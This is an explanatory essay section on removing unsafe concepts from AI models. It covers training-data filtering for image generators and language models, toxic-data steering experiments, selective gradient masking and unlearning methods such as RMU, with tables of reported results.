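A more famous case is Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, from June 2024. PetaPixel's *Stable Diffusion 3 AI Makes Eldritch Body Horror Abominations* (2024) describes a user who asked for "a person napping in a living room" and got a monstrously distorted body, although the model was good at writing text in pictures. In DIOcheng's thread *Girl lying on the grass*, on the model's download site, users complained that the older SDXL could draw this scene but the new model could not. One user found that the model drew people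 well only when they faced the camera.

Many users blamed Stable Diffusion 3's poor images of people on the removal of adult content. Techzine's *Stable Diffusion 3 is a step back for AI images of humans* reported this as speculation, but also quoted researchers at AssemblyAI who thought that filtering had made version 2 worse at depicting people. Stability AI's *License Update*, published a few weeks after the release, acknowledged serious problems with body poses and with words that were too rare in the training set, but didn't mention filtering. In October, Stability AI's *Introducing Stable Diffusion 3.5* conceded only that the earlier model had not fully met the company's standards. PetaPixel's *Stable Diffusion 3.5 Can Generate Pictures of Women Lying Down on Grass* (2024) reports that the company announced the new model with a picture of a woman lying on grass.

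None of this shows what caused the distortions. An aggressive filter could have made some poses rare, since people in sexual pictures are often lying down, but the collection might have lacked those poses anyway. Filtering also doesn't necessarily distort bodies. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* says that OpenAI removed the most explicit sexual and violent pictures from the training data, yet Techzine named DALL·E 3 as a generator that made Stable Diffusion 3 Medium look poor by comparison. Settling the question would require training the same model with and without the filter, and none of these accounts includes such a test.

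### Seven mixtures of training pictures

*No Safe Dose* (Friedrich, Helff and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled comparison of this kind, though not on Stable Diffusion. The researchers trained one design of image generator on seven collections of pictures. They used a classifier called LlavaGuard to identify unsafe training pictures in nine categories, including nudity, violence and self-harm. They then generated pictures from the same 10,000 prompts with each trained model and used LlavaGuard to classify the results.

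| Training pictures | Unsafe training pictures | Unsafe share of training | Unsafe share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.94 million | 0 | 0% | 16.6% |
| 7.94 million | 96,000 | 1.2% | 20.6% |
| 8.24 million | 412,000 | 5% | 25.5% |
| 8.64 million | 829,000 | 9.6% | 26.4% |
| 1 million | 12,100 | 1.2% | 21.5% |
| 1 million | 96,000 | 9.6% | 26.2% |
| 100,000 | 1,200 | 1.2% | 23.5% |

The output figures are high because 9,000 of the prompts were meant to elicit unsafe pictures. On the 1,000 safe prompts, between 0.5% and 1.5% of each model's pictures were unsafe, and the training mixture made no clear difference.

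Raising the share of unsafe pictures in the training data from zero to 1.2% increased unsafe output by 4 percentage points, while raising it from 5% to 9.6% added less than one point. A filter that removes half the unsafe pictures from a badly contaminated collection may therefore reduce unsafe output very little.

Friedrich and colleagues conclude that unsafe output depends on the share of unsafe pictures in the training collection, not on their number. Their best evidence is that the same 96,000 unsafe pictures led to 20.6% unsafe output in a collection of 7.94 million and 26.2% in a collection of 1 million. But every model trained for 100,000 steps of 256 pictures, or 25.6 million pictures in all, so it trained on each unsafe picture about 26 times with the small collection and about three times with the large one. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the effect of the share from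 the effect of the total number of times the model trains on an unsafe picture. The difference matters to a developer who plans to train for longer on the same collection.

The training mixture had the strongest effect on nudity and sexual content. Nudity made up 4.5% of all output with the original collection and 2.7% after the researchers removed every picture that LlavaGuard flagged, so about 60% of it remained. Hate and self-harm showed no clear relationship with the mixture. The researchers suggest that a model needs examples to learn what nudity looks like, while hate depends more on context, which the text encoder may supply.

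They then tested how much the text encoder contributes. Their image generator, like most, uses an encoder that others had already trained on unfiltered data. With ordinary CLIP as the encoder, 14.7% of the fully filtered model's pictures were unsafe. With SafeCLIP, a version of CLIP trained to suppress unsafe meanings, 9.6% were. The text encoder therefore accounts for about a third of the unsafe output that remained after filtering. Some of the rest may come from unsafe training pictures that LlavaGuard missed, or may be safe output that it wrongly flagged. Estimates of the fully filtered model's unsafe output ranged from 9.2% to 19.3% across the four classifiers they tried, but under all four, models with more unsafe training pictures had higher rates of unsafe output.

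According to Friedrich and colleagues, filtering does not measurably reduce image quality. FID stayed between 27.7 and 28.1 for the four largest collections, and other general scores barely changed, but these tests used only COCO's everyday scenes. The filter removed only 1.2% of the collection, whereas Stability AI's first filter removed enough pictures of people to make portraits worse. The training pictures came from other AI generators, and a filter might make more mistakes on photographs from the web.

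Further training undid much of the benefit. The researchers fine-tuned each model on about 3,100 attractive pictures, none of which LlavaGuard had flagged. Unsafe output from the fully filtered model rose from 16.6% to 25.3%. They suggest that the model became more capable and realistic in general, which also helped it draw unsafe things. If so, the model already had most of what it needed to draw them before fine-tuning.

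### Building the target from its parts

Image generators can combine things that never appeared together in their training data, such as an astronaut and a horse. This ability works against filtering because a model can build the removed concept from parts it learned separately, which is called recomposition. Even if a developer removes every picture of a massacre, the model can still learn blood from surgical pictures, rifles from hunting pictures and people lying on the ground from picnic pictures. A prompt can then combine these into a massacre.

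As with the child and the glass of wine, a filter can prevent the combination only by removing harmless parts too. For example, removing surgical pictures from the training data would make a model less able to generate images of blood, but it would also lose the ability to depict surgery. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* that current filters give limited protection and make models less general.

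Even when a model can assemble a harmful concept from benign parts, it does better if its training data includes examples of the whole concept. In Friedrich and colleagues' experiment, nudity became more common in the model's output as the share of unsafe training pictures rose from zero to 5%. Filtering out such examples can make the concept rarer or cruder in the output without preventing it entirely.

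Recomposition doesn't require concepts to overlap inside the model. If the directions for blood, rifles and people are at right angles, each is easy to delete separately, but the model can also combine them freely because adding one doesn't disturb the others. A better separated model might therefore be easier to edit but at least as good at recomposition.

### Filtering facts out of text

Filtering has worked much better for factual knowledge in language models. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats. They built a two-stage filter to remove that text.

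1. A program searches each document for terms from a list that a language model had drawn up from papers on hazardous biology. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stay in the collection. This was true of about 92% of the documents in the main training set.
2. A classifier reads the remaining documents and removes those that it judges to contain hazardous knowledge.

The strictest version of the filter skips the second stage and removes every document that the first stage catches, which is 8.4% of the main training set. The researchers tested the models with multiple-choice questions about dual-use biology. They removed questions that other language models could answer from the options alone, because always choosing the longest option scored 46% on the original test. In a harder version, the model had to judge each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models scored about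 as well as guessing on the harder version, and the researchers saw no loss in abilities unrelated to biology.

The filtered models' lack of hazardous knowledge also lasted through further training. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on up to 300 million tokens of hazardous biology text, the filtered models resisted learning it more than ten times as well as models with the best safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia articles quickly undid those later safeguards but didn't restore any hazardous knowledge to the filtered models. By contrast, training the filtered image generator on a few thousand harmless pictures brought back a good deal of unsafe output.

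The difference probably depends on whether a model can recompose the missing concept from other things it has learned. A model that has never seen someone's phone number can't work it out from other phone numbers. Many facts about a particular virus can't be worked out either, because they come from a small number of experiments and don't follow from general biology. A nude figure is closer to a combination of familiar parts. The contrast could shrink as language models get better at reasoning, since a stronger model may be able to derive some of the missing facts. The models in this experiment were small and had not been trained to follow instructions.

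O'Brien and colleagues also distinguish knowledge from propensities, such as a tendency to write toxic text. Two earlier studies had found that models trained on data without toxic or harmful text were sometimes easier to trick into harmful answers. O'Brien's team suspects that filtering works for precise facts, which appear in few documents, but not for behaviour that needs no precise knowledge. Their results fit this hypothesis but don't prove it.

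A filtered model can still use hazardous information that someone puts in the prompt. When the researchers gave filtered models the abstract of a biology paper and a question about it, the models answered well. An extra safeguard that scrambles the model's activations on hazardous text prevented this, but no model they tested resisted the abstracts and fine-tuning combined.

### Adding toxic text to make toxicity easier to suppress

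If a model still tends to produce toxic language after its training data has been filtered, it may be better to give the model a clear representation of toxicity and then steer it away from toxic output. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* by adding toxic text to the training data.

The first experiment used a tiny network that had to represent 12 features in four dimensions. The researchers defined a feature's entanglement as the largest absolute cosine between its direction and any other feature's direction. With 12 directions in four dimensions, the average entanglement can't be lower than about 0.43. A group of features that was rare in the training data was more entangled than the rest, and the difference shrank as the researchers added examples. This agrees with Elhage and colleagues' finding that rare features tend to share directions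 with others.

For the main experiment, they trained language models with a billion parameters on about 20 billion tokens of clean web text, plus posts from 4chan, an internet forum notorious for abuse. The 4chan posts made up between 0% and 25% of the total. They kept the amount of clean text the same, so any harm could not come from having less of it. They trained two models on each mixture.

Linear probes recognised toxicity better on the model trained with 25% toxic text than on the clean model. The average gain was only about one percentage point, but it was much larger in a few parts of the model, which are the parts that matter for steering. The researchers then steered each model by pushing the activations of 30 attention heads (separate units within the attention layers) away from toxicity. The table compares the clean model with the one trained on 10% toxic text, which gave the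 best results. Toxicity is scored from 0 to 100 on two sets of prompts, ToxiGen and Real Toxicity Prompts. The loss measures how badly the model predicts ordinary web text, so lower is better.

| Training text | Steering | ToxiGen | Real Toxicity Prompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| Clean | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| Clean | Medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
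| Clean | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% toxic | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% toxic | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% toxic | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% toxic | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the model trained with toxic text was more toxic than the clean model, but with steering it was less toxic at every strength. On ToxiGen, weakly steering this model produced less toxic text than strongly steering the clean one, and damaged its predictions far less. When toxic text exceeded 10% of the training data, toxicity after steering began to rise again but stayed below the clean model's level.

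The case is weaker on Real Toxicity Prompts, where the two models had about the same trade-off. Medium steering of the model trained with toxic text gave a toxicity of 14.3 at a loss of 2.85, and strong steering of the clean model gave 13.3 at 2.88. Medium and strong steering also damaged the model trained with toxic text more than the clean one. If the only change were that toxicity overlapped less with other features, the same steering should have done less damage. Training with toxic text may also have made the steering larger or more effective. The researchers measured overlap between features only in the tiny network. In the language models they measured how well probes could recognise toxicity, and a probe can recognise a concept even if its direction overlaps with others.

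Other methods also reduced toxicity more in the model trained with 10% toxic text than in the clean model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, lowered toxicity on ToxiGen to 27.5 in the model trained with toxic text and 38.9 in the clean model. After ordinary fine-tuning the difference was small, with scores of 37.6 and 39.3.

This approach only suppresses the target, so anyone who downloads the weights and turns off the steering gets a more toxic model than clean training would have produced. Nudity in image generators may not behave the same way. Stable Diffusion 2 offers a rough check, because its developer had filtered adult content from its training data and the I2P team applied their own steering method to it. At the strongest setting, steering reduced inappropriate pictures on the sexual prompts from 29% to 5% for version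 2 and from 35% to 6% for version 1.4. Filtering evidently didn't make nudity much harder to suppress, but these figures don't measure the effect on benign images such as statues and swimmers.

### Reserving part of the model for the target

Another way to keep a concept apart is to decide in advance which weights will store it. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) do this with selective gradient masking in *Beyond Data Filtering*, partly in response to the errors that filters make. They cite a classifier for hazardous biology that catches 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous, so a developer who relies on it discards more harmless documents than harmful ones.

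During training, a program calculates a gradient for each weight and uses it to adjust the weight to reduce the error. Selective gradient masking changes some of these gradients.

1. Before training, the developer reserves a small part of every layer for the target. In the main experiment this was one of 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 neurons in each feed-forward layer.
2. A classifier sorts the training text into target text, text that is confidently benign, and everything else.
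3. On target text, the program calculates all the gradients as usual and then sets those for the ordinary weights to zero. Only the reserved weights learn from this text.
4. On confidently benign text, the program switches the reserved weights off, so the ordinary weights learn to manage without them.
5. On everything else, all the weights learn normally.
6. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

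Suppose an article on cell division gives a reserved weight a gradient of 0.4 and an ordinary weight a gradient of 0.3. The program sets the 0.3 to zero, so the ordinary weight doesn't change.

The method can work even when the classifier misses some target text. Once the reserved weights have begun to specialise, the model also uses them to process unlabelled target text, so training on that text mostly changes those weights. Shilov and colleagues tested this on simple stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the target. In one run, they left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. The method handled unlabelled text better in larger models, though the largest had only 64 million parameters.

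They then trained models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia, with biology as the knowledge to remove. They also trained two comparison models on filtered data, one without biology articles and the other without articles on biology, medicine, chemistry, or earth and environment. For any given level of performance on the other subjects, selective gradient masking left the model worse at biology than either filter did. On medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment, the finished model did better than the model trained without any of those subjects, but worse than the one trained without biology alone. It had evidently learned something from medical articles while picking up less of the biology in them.

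The drawback was that the model needed about 5% or 6% more computation than an ordinary one to reach the same performance on general knowledge. The researchers measured only how well the models predicted text, because models this small can't answer difficult questions about hazardous biology.

Shilov and colleagues checked whether the biology was really gone by fine-tuning the models on a mixture of biology and other text until they predicted biology as well as an ordinary model. One of the models had learned biology normally and then unlearned it with RMU, the activation-changing method described earlier.

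| Method | Fine-tuning steps to recover biology | Tokens of biology text |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Filtering biology | 325 | 85 million |
| Filtering biology and related subjects | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

RMU's loss has the form

L = ‖h(x_f) − c·u‖² + α·‖h(x_r) − h₀(x_r)‖²

where x_f is target text, x_r is other text, h is the activation at one chosen layer and h₀ is its value in the original model. The random direction is u, c sets how far along it the activations on target text should lie, and α sets how strongly the second term protects other text. RMU usually changes only a few layers, so much of what the model knew about biology may survive in the others. That would explain why fine-tuning brings it back so quickly.

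Retraining took about equally long with the other three methods, so the extra separation didn't make the model harder to retrain than simple filtering did. But it does let the developer keep the biology knowledge. One training run yields both a full model and a version without the reserved weights, and a company could give the full model only to people such as medical researchers.

### Six models with graded separation

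Wybitul and colleagues used selective gradient masking to produce the more and less entangled language models mentioned earlier. They trained six models on the same Wikipedia data and at the same size, but applied the method for only the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of training. They then used standard methods to unlearn biology from all six models, rather than deleting the reserved weights, and compared the damage.

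By three measures, including the variance entanglement score described earlier, biology moved further from the other subjects as masking took up more of the training. Most of the change came between masking shares of 40% and 60%, so the models fall roughly into two groups. General subjects and the subjects closest to biology also moved apart, but only a quarter to a third as much.

The researchers used RMU and two other unlearning methods. Weighted gradient ascent trains the model to predict biology text badly and other text well, concentrating on the biology words the model predicts most confidently. Weight divergence regularisation trains the model on other text while pushing its weights away from their original values. The researchers compared the models after each had become worse at predicting biology text by the same amount.

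At that point, the most separated models had lost about four times less of their other knowledge than the least separated one under weighted gradient ascent and RMU. Under weight divergence regularisation they had lost about 1.3 times less, and the error ranges overlapped. The effect may be weaker because this method's loss doesn't use any biology text, so it has no direct way to single out what biology and the other subjects have in common. RMU did very little damage to any of the models, so its fourfold improvement is small in absolute terms. The model with 20% masking was an exception under RMU, doing about as well as the most separated models.

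Performance fell more in medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment than in subjects further from biology. Either their closeness to biology or the lack of examples telling the unlearning methods to protect them could explain the greater damage. Under weighted gradient ascent, the least separated model lost about four times as much in these subjects as the most separated models. The models ranked in the same order under weight divergence regularisation, again with overlapping errors, but in no clear order under RMU.

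Although the data and the unlearning methods stayed the same, the researchers acknowledge that they changed the training procedure, which could affect more than entanglement. Most obviously, it could affect where the model stores biology. Selective gradient masking gathers biology into a small set of weights, and an unlearning method might do less damage because most of the weights it needs to change are in one place. A model could store biology in a few weights and still represent it much like medicine, or spread it over many weights and represent it quite differently. Separating the two explanations would require models of both kinds. The researchers also appear to have trained only one model at each level. They repeated each unlearning run five times, but that doesn't show how much two models trained the same way would differ.

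### Whether this carries over to images

Neither team tried selective gradient masking on an image generator. It should be possible in principle, because a denoiser also learns through gradients, and a developer could reserve some of its neurons for pictures labelled as nude. Reserving neurons in the denoiser would not change the ready-made text encoder, which would probably still contribute some unsafe output, as it did in Friedrich and colleagues' experiment.

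Some training data is also hard to label. An article about cell division is clearly about biology, and most articles about medieval trade are not. A marble nude is harder to label, as earlier sections explained. If the developer counts it as benign, the ordinary weights will learn the shape of an unclothed body from statues and the look of skin from swimmers. They may then combine the two even after the developer deletes everything in the reserved part.

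The biology experiment largely avoids this problem because many biological facts appear only in articles about biology. Training the concepts apart can keep an image generator from storing nudity and statues in the same weights, which might make later erasure less damaging, as it did in the language models. But the generator would still learn most of what a nude figure looks like from the benign pictures.
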